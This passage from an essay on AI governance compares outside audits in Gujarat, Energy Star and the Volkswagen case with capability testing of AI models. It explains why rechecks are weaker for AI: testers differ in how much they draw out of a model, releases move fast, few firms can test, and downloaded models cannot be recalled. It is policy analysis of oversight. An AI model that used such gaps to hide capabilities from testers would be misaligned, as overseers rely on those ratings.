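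### Where the comparison fails

Auditors in Gujarat measured what came out of a chimney or a pipe, and recheckers measured the same thing days later, so the researchers could treat the second reading as the truth and pay auditors for matching it. A second test of an AI model's capabilities can't be treated as the truth in this way, because the next tester may have better tools and get more out of the model. Rewarding testers for agreeing with one another would therefore be a mistake. A scheme for AI might instead pay a bonus to testers who got more out of a model than its developer had.

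A passed spot check is also weaker evidence about a model than about an appliance, because users may later find ways to draw out capabilities that the test missed. New ways of using a refrigerator will not double its electricity use a year after it passes its test.

Time is a bigger problem for AI models than for appliances. Energy Star can retest on a yearly cycle because a refrigerator stays on sale for years. Volkswagen confessed 16 months after the university published its road tests, and OpenAI went from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6.2 Astra in less than a third of that time. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a model or the software around it can make parts of an audit misleading within days or weeks.

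A late check is still useful because it tests the developer as well as the model. If an outsider showed in 2027 that OpenAI had rated Sol too low, the public could do little about Sol but would have good reason to distrust OpenAI's next low rating. The auditors in Gujarat were also rechecked after they had done their work, and they behaved better because they expected the rechecks.

Other industries also have many more people who can do the checking. Energy Star relies on more than 500 recognised laboratories and more than 20 certification bodies, and the Gujarat experiment drew on dozens of audit firms that could all do the same job. Only a few dozen organisations worldwide test leading AI models, and they specialise, so assigning them at random might leave a virology expert assessing a browser attack. A public body could choose the testers instead, which would still take the choice away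 from the developer.

Even a well-established checker with a fixed formula can have too few staff to keep up. The National Vulnerability Database slowed sharply in February 2024, and by May more than 90% of the flaws added since then were still unanalysed, according to VulnCheck.

Access is easier to arrange than skill. The engineers in West Virginia needed only a car that anyone could buy and instruments that fitted in the back, but an AI tester may need a helpful-only model that the public can't get. However, Brundage and colleagues note that companies already share sensitive information, under carefully controlled terms, with financial auditors, product-testing laboratories and the security specialists they hire to break into their systems. The FAA can likewise inspect Boeing's designs without publishing them.

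The car system can tolerate mistakes because faults usually show up in a few cars at a time, and the maker can then repair the rest. A model's first serious failure could be the catastrophe its rating covered. A developer that runs its model on its own computers can withdraw it within hours, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, which is faster than any carmaker can fix brakes. But once people have downloaded a model, its developer can't recall it.
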